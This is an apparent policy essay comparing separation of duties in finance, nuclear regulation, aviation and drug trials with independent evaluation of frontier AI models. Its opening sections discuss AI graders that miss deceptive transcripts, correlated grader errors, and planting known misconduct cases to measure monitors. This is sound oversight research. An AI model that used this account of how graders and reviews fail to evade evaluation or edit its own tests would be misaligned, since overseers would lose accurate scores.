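| Approved procedure | The program that records a payment | The program that runs the test and records the score |
| Untrusted input | An invoice from a supplier | The answers of the model under test |
| Integrity check | Comparing the ledger with the stock | Rerunning a sample of tests and comparing scores with the original logs |
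| Permanent log | A list of entries that nobody can erase | A record of each run and code change that the model cannot edit |

Clark and Wilson added a rule that anyone who can certify a procedure must not be able to run it. Otherwise one person could approve a fraudulent procedure and then run it. Someone must also certify that the permissions keep incompatible duties apart.

These rules would still let Opus 4.6 find a bug and write a fix. But the repaired test would count as a new procedure and lose its approval until someone other than Opus 4.6 had certified it. That person would have to understand the change and, ideally, run the old and new code on a model whose results were already known. An unexpected change in that model's score would reveal many faults that are hard to see in the code.

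Time pressure is the obvious obstacle to careful review. If an engineer approves fifty patches in an afternoon without reading them, the lab formally requires a second check that isn't happening. A lab could reduce the burden by certifying only the code that affects a safety decision and freezing that code before the final tests. A complete ban on AI help would probably make evaluations worse, since people make mistakes in test code too, and nobody could search hundreds of millions of transcripts by hand.

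Clark-Wilson is also limited because it protects the procedure and the data but doesn't ensure that the grader has good judgement. If an approved grader mistakes a deceptive answer for an honest one, the system will follow the procedure and still record the wrong score.

### Why a different model is only partly independent

The natural remedy is to have another company's model do the grading. This should reduce bias towards a familiar style, and the grader is less likely to have picked up the same faults in training. But the two models may still share faults, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, often with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of each other's models.

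In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap in errors across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models, which a lab would want as graders, also had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

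Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and a grader misses 20 of them. A second grader of equal skill whose errors were independent of the first's would miss a fifth of those 20, leaving 4. A copy of the first grader might miss nearly all 20. If a rival's model missed 60% of them, 12 would remain. The rival's model would clearly be worth using, but a lab that assumed its errors were fully independent would think 4 cases had been missed instead of 12.

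To use a competitor's model as the judge, a lab may have to send transcripts from an unreleased product to that competitor. It could avoid this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but such models are usually less capable than the ones they would have to judge.

People can check the graders, but reading a few transcripts at random works poorly when misconduct is rare. If 20 bad transcripts are among the roughly 9,900 that the grader has cleared, someone who reads 200 of them has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the 20. Planting known cases is more efficient. If evaluators mix in 50 transcripts that people have already confirmed to be bad, a grader that misses a fifth of bad transcripts will miss about 10 of them, and the evaluators will see those misses. They can also count how many of those 10 a second grader misses, which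 measures how much the graders' misses overlap instead of assuming that they don't.

The planted cases have to resemble real misconduct, including kinds that no model has been trained to spot. The evaluators also have to keep the cases, like held-out test questions, away from the graders, the model under test and the team that trains them.

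## How does finance keep these roles apart?

Finance separates these roles within a firm, between a firm and its auditor, and between the people who build a bank's mathematical models and those who check them. Each set of rules developed after expensive failures.

### Barings and the trader who kept his own records

Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its futures business in Singapore. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Nick Leeson, who ran the business, had permission to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Whenever he bought in one city he was supposed to sell in the other, so that a fall in the market would cost Barings almost nothing. For two and a half years he also made large one-sided bets without permission, mainly on Japanese share prices and government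 bonds. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises a Bank of England inquiry's findings about these bets.

Leeson started as a trader in Singapore in 1992 and opened account 88888 to record inexperienced traders' mistakes. Staff were supposed to clear it every day. In June 1993 Barings promoted him to general manager, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. He then ran both trading and the back office, which processes paperwork and settles trades.

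Suppose Leeson bets on a rise in share prices and has lost £1 million by the evening. The exchange demands about £1 million in cash as security. If someone else ran the back office, its staff would now have a statement showing a trade that Leeson wasn't allowed to make, and a demand for cash that they would have to explain to London. Because Leeson ran it, he could deal with the evidence himself:

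1. He put losing trades in account 88888, where they did not reduce his reported profits.
2. He kept the account out of his reports to London.
3. He entered false trades that made his permitted trading look very profitable.
4. He asked London for the cash, and London sent it.

The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, described most of these devices in its coverage of the collapse. The cash transfers were the only evidence Leeson couldn't hide, because the money had left London. Just before the collapse, Barings had sent Singapore twice the whole group's capital. Managers did not question these payments or ask how supposedly low-risk trading could produce, at one point, over 60% of the revenue from the group's worldwide derivatives business. The government told Parliament in July 1995 that London even had some information about the secret account, but nobody had analysed it (Hansard, 1995).

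Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore business in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson, a trader, no longer run the back office. Management responded too slowly to some of their recommendations and ignored others. By the end of December the hidden losses had passed £200 million. The group had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then. By 27 February they had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

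The inquiry concluded that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any control system. But it also blamed managers who did not understand the business, and reporting lines so confused that nobody took responsibility for Leeson during 1994. A separate head of settlement who reported to Leeson would have helped little, because Leeson, as general manager, could have told them what to record.

The remedy is therefore to move recording, along with custody of the accounts and cash, to a back office that answers to someone other than the head of trading. Traders keep execution, while senior managers and an independent risk department handle authorisation by setting limits on what traders may do. But all of these people work for the bank, which also writes its own annual accounts. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million despite the hidden losses, which its outside auditors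 had also missed.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

A listed company writes its own accounts, much as a lab writes its own system card, but the law requires an outside auditor to check the accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also done Enron's internal audits for several years in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

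Enron moved debts and poor investments into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its chief financial officer ran some of them. In November 2001 Enron admitted it should have included several of them, and cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron. David Duncan, the Houston partner who led the audit, had much more to lose, because Enron was his main client. When Carl Bass, a partner in the firm's technical standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001. Enron had influenced who checked its books, as the hospital's purchasing clerk did when she could choose her own checker.

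Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents as investigators began looking into the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, which ended its work auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud, this one at the telecoms company WorldCom, also an Andersen client. The Act addressed several weaknesses.

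| Weakness before 2002 | What the Act requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors sold consulting to the companies they audited | Auditors may not sell audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems | Tax advice and some other services, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance |
| A partner could depend on one client for many years | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years | The same firm can keep the client for decades |
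| Managers could choose who checked their accounts | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The fee still comes from the company |
| Investors heard little about weak controls | Managers must report each year on whether their financial controls work, and a larger company's auditor must test that claim | Smaller companies can skip the auditor's test |
| Accounting firms reviewed one another | A public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects them | The SEC controls the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board |

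Reviews between firms had been a weak check. Deloitte passed Andersen in one of them at about the time of Enron's bankruptcy.

The Act left all four roles with the company. Its managers still approve deals, carry them out, look after the assets and write the accounts. But Congress took control of the independent check away from them by having the audit committee choose the auditor and the PCAOB inspect auditors. This gives some support to the view that labs are best placed to write their own system cards, since companies still write their own accounts, but finance also relies on an auditor whom managers can't choose or dismiss. Anthropic's trust has the power to approve outside reviewers, which partly provides this independence.

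The audited company still pays for its audit, as most bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings. If Enron had bought no consulting from Andersen, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. The audit committee reduces the pressure on the auditor to please the company because its members don't manage the business, but they are directors of the company, and few directors would want to announce that last year's profits were wrong.

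### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation funded mostly by a compulsory fee on public companies and broker-dealers. A company can replace its auditor, but it can't replace the PCAOB or stop paying the fee.

Inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and firms with fewer than 100 listed clients at least once every three years. They choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random. The main published figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported the latest figures for the six largest firms:

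| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB (2026) notes in its inspection reports that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The deficiency rates probably also overstate how often auditors fall short, since inspectors look for difficult cases. Even so, before the PCAOB existed, investors had no comparable public record showing that a quarter of a large firm's inspected audits had serious gaps.

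EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A commentator was more doubtful in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculated that if the recent trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and that the chance of luck explaining the fall from 20% to 8% was about 1 in 14,000.

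This calculation makes luck a poor explanation for the fall, but better audits, an easier selection of audits and more lenient inspectors would each produce it. The commentator suspects more lenient inspectors, partly because of how the PCAOB released the reports. In 2025 it dated all four firms' reports the same day and published a study explaining the improvement. In 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, and the board released the reports without explaining a much larger improvement. A firm sees its report in draft and has 30 days to challenge the findings, so the board may have removed some after firms objected.

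He admits that this is speculation. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is low but not extraordinary. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would largely settle the question, but the law keeps the drafts confidential. Readers of the PCAOB's reports, like readers of a redacted review of an AI lab, can see the conclusion but not what the inspected party persuaded the inspector to change.

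In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and given its work to the SEC. Senate Republicans dropped the plan in June (Hill, 2025, *Senate Republican Plan Would Cut CFPB Funds, Keep PCAOB*). The PCAOB kept its legal status, but the SEC has since replaced all but one of its board members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, which gives him expertise but raises an obvious question about his independence from the firms the PCAOB oversees.

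The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. Disciplinary cases fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). These figures don't prove that inspectors were lenient, but a body can be independent of the firms it inspects and still depend heavily on the officials who set its budget. This is also a difficulty for a similar body for AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for.

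### Effective challenge of bank models

Banks use mathematical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default or how much a trading desk could lose in a day. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many of these models underestimated how likely different investments were to lose value at the same time. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, argues that too few people had challenged the models.

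*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7, told banks how to organise that challenge. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC had already issued guidance on validating models in 2000, but that evidently did not prevent the failures of 2008. The 2011 guidance covered the whole life of a model, including who had the authority to restrict its use.

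The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The guidance says effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

Suppose a bank's lending team builds a model that predicts 2% of a group of borrowers will default. If the reviewer's bonus grows with the number of loans, she has a reason to overlook signs that the true figure may be 4%. The guidance therefore calls for reviewers who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. It also suggests linking their pay to the quality of their reviews. An impartial reviewer who knows little about lending may still miss the error, perhaps because she doesn't realise that the data come only from years when house prices were rising. If she finds the error but the head of lending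 can ignore her, the bank may make the loans anyway.

Under the guidance, validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to senior people. A bank should not use a model with significant unresolved faults, except under very tight limits, and should reject one whose faults it can't fix. It should also review each model at least once a year. Developers may do some of the testing themselves, since they know the model best, but someone independent must review that work critically and do further testing.

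Under this arrangement, the developers still handle execution, which means building the model, and the bank keeps custody of it. The validators take over much of the recording by writing their own assessment of how well the model works. They also gain some influence over authorisation, because a bad assessment should stop or restrict the model's use. However, the validators usually work for the same bank, and its senior managers can still reorganise their department. Government examiners also provide an outside check.

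### Why bank validation is the closest parallel to AI evaluation

A company auditor mostly compares claims about past transactions with documents, cash and stock. A bank's validator, like an AI evaluator, has to judge how a model will perform in conditions that may be new. The validator and the evaluator must both choose tests and decide how hard to look for faults. They also need information from the people who built the model, who are likely to view it favourably. The 2011 guidance says that a developer is an important source of information but can't be the only source for judging a model's quality.

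The guidance also covers some ways a truthful report can mislead. It recommends testing a model on data its developers did not use to build it, and comparing its results with those of other models. It warns that a model's users are less likely to question results that suit them. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities suits an AI lab in this way. Anthropic followed up only the survey answers that implied more risk, which is the pattern the guidance describes, though perhaps nobody intended it.

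OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks reasonably competent, but its incentives look weaker because it is internal, and its influence looks weaker because it can only make recommendations. An outside evaluator such as METR has better incentives, but it can't stop a release, and its competence is of limited use when the lab withholds the evidence. Effective challenge is therefore a harder and more useful standard than independence alone.

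The comparison is weaker when it comes to learning from results. A bank's validator can check a trading model's predictions against daily losses, which bankers call back-testing. The model may predict a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or about two or three days out of 250. If the bank exceeds it on ten, the chance of that happening by luck is less than one in a thousand, assuming that one day's result doesn't affect the next, so the model is almost certainly wrong. An AI evaluator who says that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon has no daily results to check against, and a single failure could be the disaster that the evaluation was supposed to prevent.

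Banks also lose their own money when a model is badly wrong, so their managers have a selfish reason to want good validators. That incentive didn't protect banks in 2008, and it is weaker for an AI lab when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders.

### The rules in force now

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it calls only for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and adds that the quality of validation depends on rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk department.

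This is partly a change of emphasis. The 2011 guidance already called independence a means to an end and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. The change also has a good argument behind it, since a separate department that approves everything is worthless. But outsiders can see an organisation chart much more easily than they can judge rigour, so a bank that wants a friendly reviewer will find it easier to defend one under the new wording.

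The revised guidance also allows that an "urgent business need" may justify using a model before anyone has validated it, as long as the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limits and considers restricting its use. The older text allowed early use where validation was not feasible, for example because of a lack of data. An urgent need is a looser condition, because any company with a launch date could claim to have one.

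Banks do not have to follow the guidance. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, the kind of model that the frontier labs build, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". That is true, but a new and fast-changing model seems to need independent challenge more than an old one does. The regulators do say that a bank's general risk management should cover whatever the guidance leaves out, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says they will ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

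In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for assessing how banks use generative AI and agents. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. One of the framework's sixteen components is internal audit and independent challenge, and the OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework also covers only banks' use of AI, so it doesn't apply to how a lab tests a model that no bank has adopted.

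## How do aviation, nuclear power and medicine keep these roles apart?

In all three industries, the company that makes the product also does most of the testing. An aircraft manufacturer flies its own test flights, a reactor's owner writes the safety analysis, and a drug company runs the trials of its own drug. US regulators have concentrated on who controls the record and the final approval, usually after letting the wrong party control one of them.

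### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to build up a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards, while also making nuclear weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency.

The commission cared about safety, and its officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. But their more immediate worry was that strict rules would discourage companies from investing. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

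A dispute in 1956 showed how this worry could affect a decision. In January, a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he intended to go to the ground-breaking ceremony.

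The commission refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress's oversight committee only if the members kept it confidential. In August it granted the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. So the same agency wanted the reactor built, decided whether to allow it and controlled who could read the main evidence against it.

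The oversight committee considered splitting the commission, but its staff advised against this, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. In 1957 Congress made a smaller change. It let the commission keep the power to approve reactors but made the expert panel permanent by law. It also ordered the commission to publish the panel's reports on licence applications, so the commission could no longer hide its experts' doubts, and required a public hearing on every reactor.

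This was not enough to keep the public's trust. In 1971, after experiments had cast doubt on the emergency systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting, the commission rushed to issue interim rules, partly to avoid delaying new plants. Public hearings on those rules took 135 days and revealed that the commission's own experts disagreed about them.

Critics called the agency's double role a conflict of interest, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) summary of its own history. The 1973 oil embargo gave supporters of nuclear power a separate reason to split the agency. President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and do it faster. People who wanted more caution and people who wanted more reactors could therefore both support the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety.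 A second agency took over development and later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

After the split, officials responsible for promoting nuclear power could no longer easily overrule safety judgements. But the new regulator, though independent, was still not well informed. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants before, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

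### Inspectors at the plant

Before 1978, the NRC's inspectors worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. The head of the agency's inspection office acknowledged in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau, 1977) that the inspectors therefore had to put a lot of trust in the owners' records. The hospital's auditor would be in the same position if she compared slips with invoices all week and rarely entered the storeroom.

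Volgenau recommended basing at least one inspector full time at each site. He estimated that this would raise inspectors' hours on site from 175,000 to 375,000 a year, multiply their direct observations and measurements by eight, and cost about 30% more. He also considered keeping an inspector in every control room around the clock. That would have cost nearly 90% more than the existing programme without adding any direct measurements, because little of importance happens at a plant at night.

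Volgenau compared five arrangements and recommended resident inspectors, though he thought this option carried the greatest risk that inspectors would lose their objectivity. Resident inspectors find more, but they may also be more likely to go along with engineers they see every day.

The NRC has tried to limit this risk. According to its description of the programme, inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose any existing relationships with its staff, and are discouraged from joining social activities with them. After Three Mile Island the agency raised the minimum to two inspectors per plant, and by 2022 it had about 150. They walk around without an escort and fetch documents themselves, so the owner has less control over what they see. Their assessments appear in public quarterly reports.

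The owner runs the plant and keeps its own logs, but the inspectors write their own record. They can also check the owner's logs against the pumps and valves, which someone reading them in a regional office can't do. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power as one precedent for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators would work inside an AI lab.

### The executive orders since 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. A February 2025 order had already required independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. In June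 2025 the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without alleging misconduct.

The agency has since been rewriting its rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought one 553-page proposal might be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. Two smaller rules from the autumn of 2026 affect the division of roles more directly.

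In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with test data and analyses from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The Department of Energy inherited the promotional half of the old Atomic Energy Commission, so the regulator will now build on safety work done under the promoter. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and point out any differences in design, site or hazards, and that the NRC will still judge safety for itself. Rejecting good test data because of its source would be wasteful, but reviewers with a deadline may accept the authorising department's conclusions along with its data.

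In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which objected to the Lake Erie reactor in 1956. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, partly so that the agency can meet the order's deadlines. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Experts' time is scarce, and the tenth copy of a design probably needs less of it than the first. But somebody has to decide in advance which designs are novel, and a company in a hurry will want to describe its design as familiar, as Boeing did with the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

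None of this puts promotion and regulation back into one agency, and speed was also part of the case for separating them in 1974. The NRC remains independent of the companies it licenses but has become less independent of a government that wants reactors built quickly. Similarly, the board that inspects US auditors has become more dependent on the officials who control its budget.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

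The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every new US airliner, but it delegates much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing these staff are called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, and they act for the FAA when they judge whether a system meets its requirements.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. So Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up.

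A Lion Air plane crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after MCAS had activated more than 20 times, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019 after it had activated four times. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

Democratic staff of a committee of the House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four cases in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests:

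- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
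- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both crashes. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the representative did not tell the FAA.
- In 2017 and 2018 a representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which a warning about disagreement between the two sensors did not work, and took no action to inform the FAA.

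The committee accepted that some of these silences broke no rule. Boeing was not required to share the simulator result. The representatives may also have had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any of the four cases, but one would expect such pressure when the company being checked pays the checker's salary.

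The FAA kept the final approval, but this did little good because Boeing controlled what the agency knew. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

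Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The FAA's own offices communicated badly with each other, and its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had regained control of the same plane by switching off the motor that MCAS was using, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if a plane could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

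### The case for delegation

The engineers who design a flight-control system know more about it than anyone else, and few of them work for the government. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even then, the agency would have to hire many of them from the manufacturers, and their knowledge would start to go out of date once they stopped designing aircraft. In 1956, congressional staff had made a similar point about nuclear engineers.

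Supporters of delegation can also point out that the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, including the two decades of large improvements in airline safety that made the MAX crashes so surprising. Delegation evidently did not prevent those improvements, though it may not have caused them.

Delegating routine work is usually defended as a way to free the regulator to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, which works only if the regulator finds out what that is. Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty, so the FAA gave less attention to the system that most needed it. A regulator that leaves much of the testing to the manufacturer still needs to decide for itself which tests to review.

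### What Congress changed, and Boeing's powers since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tried to improve the information it gets from them. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the plane's controls without a command from the pilot, and face penalties for knowingly withholding information. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

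Under the Act, the FAA also approves each new representative individually and gives them an adviser at the agency. A supervisor at the manufacturer who interferes with the representatives' work breaks the law. But Boeing still pays them. An expert panel that the Act set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

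A month before that report, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Investigators asked for the paperwork on the job, and Boeing could not find any. Boeing had failed in both manufacturing and record-keeping, and the Act's rules on design approval barely touch manufacturing.

Besides approving a design, the FAA has to certify each plane before an airline can fly it. It used to delegate this to Boeing as well, but took the power back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years. At the end of September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some planes again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors find far fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA's find in theirs, the FAA will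 have good reason to ask why.

### How a drug trial divides the work

A drug company usually designs, pays for and runs the trials that determine whether it can sell its drug. It has as much to gain from a good result as an AI lab has from a reassuring one. But at several points in a large trial, someone else holds something the company would need to bias the result.

**Registration.** The company enters the trial in a public register. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required this before the first patient joins, and a 2007 US law requires it for most drug trials within 21 days after the first patient joins. The entry states the main outcome the trial will measure, such as deaths within a year. The register keeps earlier versions of the entry, so anyone can see whether a company later reports a different outcome or nothing at all. Researchers have measured how far this has changed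 what companies report.

In a drug trial, a computer randomly assigns each patient to the drug or a placebo. If the trial is well run, a separate statistician or an outside service keeps the list of assignments, called the randomisation code, and the doctor who enrols a patient learns only the number of the package to hand over. A doctor who could see that the next place was for the placebo might save it for a sicker patient, perhaps out of kindness to a healthier one, and this would make the drug look better than it is.

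In a blinded drug trial, the packages look the same, so neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug. Blinding matters most for outcomes that depend on judgement, such as pain. It works less well when a side effect reveals who is taking the drug.

Someone has to watch for harm while a drug trial is running, and that person needs to see the results by treatment. Large trials with serious outcomes usually give this job to a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who can recommend stopping the trial. If 30 patients have died on the drug and 12 on the placebo, the committee sees both numbers, while the company's trial staff see only the total of 42 deaths.

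Keeping the company away from these interim figures also prevents it from stopping the trial when the results happen to look good. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a single analysis at the end would have a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting an effect. If the company analysed the data at five evenly spaced points and could stop at any of them, the chance would rise to about 14%. Committees use stricter thresholds for early results to keep the overall chance at 5%. An AI lab that tests checkpoint after checkpoint until one passes similarly improves its chance of getting a pass by luck.

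The company normally appoints and pays the committee and can reject its advice, so the committee's independence is limited. But the members should have no financial stake in the drug, and a company that ignored a warning about deaths would have to explain itself to the regulator later.

Statisticians open the code showing which patients received which treatment only after the company has fixed its analysis plan and locked the database. Until then, the company has nearly all of the data but can't tell whether the results are favorable. An AI evaluator who keeps the answers to a held-out test controls a similar piece of information.

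### The power to see the data and refuse

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not normally run drug trials. It receives the drug company's summary and the results for individual patients, so its statisticians can redo the analysis. Its inspectors also visit hospitals that took part and compare the medical files there with what the company submitted.

In 2000 a medical journal published the first six months of results from a large study of the painkiller Celebrex, in which the drug seemed to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers. The study had continued for longer, and FDA reviewers had access to the complete data, in which most of the advantage had disappeared. The agency therefore kept the stomach warning on the drug's label. Readers of the journal had no way to tell that anything was missing, because the published figures were accurate.

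The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let a company sell a drug unless the FDA objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept objecting that the safety evidence was inadequate, and the application was still pending when doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company must wait for the FDA's approval and show substantial evidence that its drug works.

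Companies' fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs. An application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year. Drug companies pay the agency that reviews them, as Enron paid its auditor, but they owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and they can't take an application to a more agreeable agency. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will review applications. This gives companies indirect influence through the speed of reviews, since a rushed reviewer may miss things.

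### What the three industries leave with the maker

| | Nuclear power | Airliners | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who executes | The owner builds and runs the plant | The manufacturer designs, builds and tests the plane | The company develops the drug and runs the trials |
| Who holds | The owner | The manufacturer | The company, except for the randomisation code |
| Who records | The owner, with separate public reports by resident inspectors | Mostly the manufacturer, including staff who act for the FAA | The company, with a public register and the FDA's own analysis |
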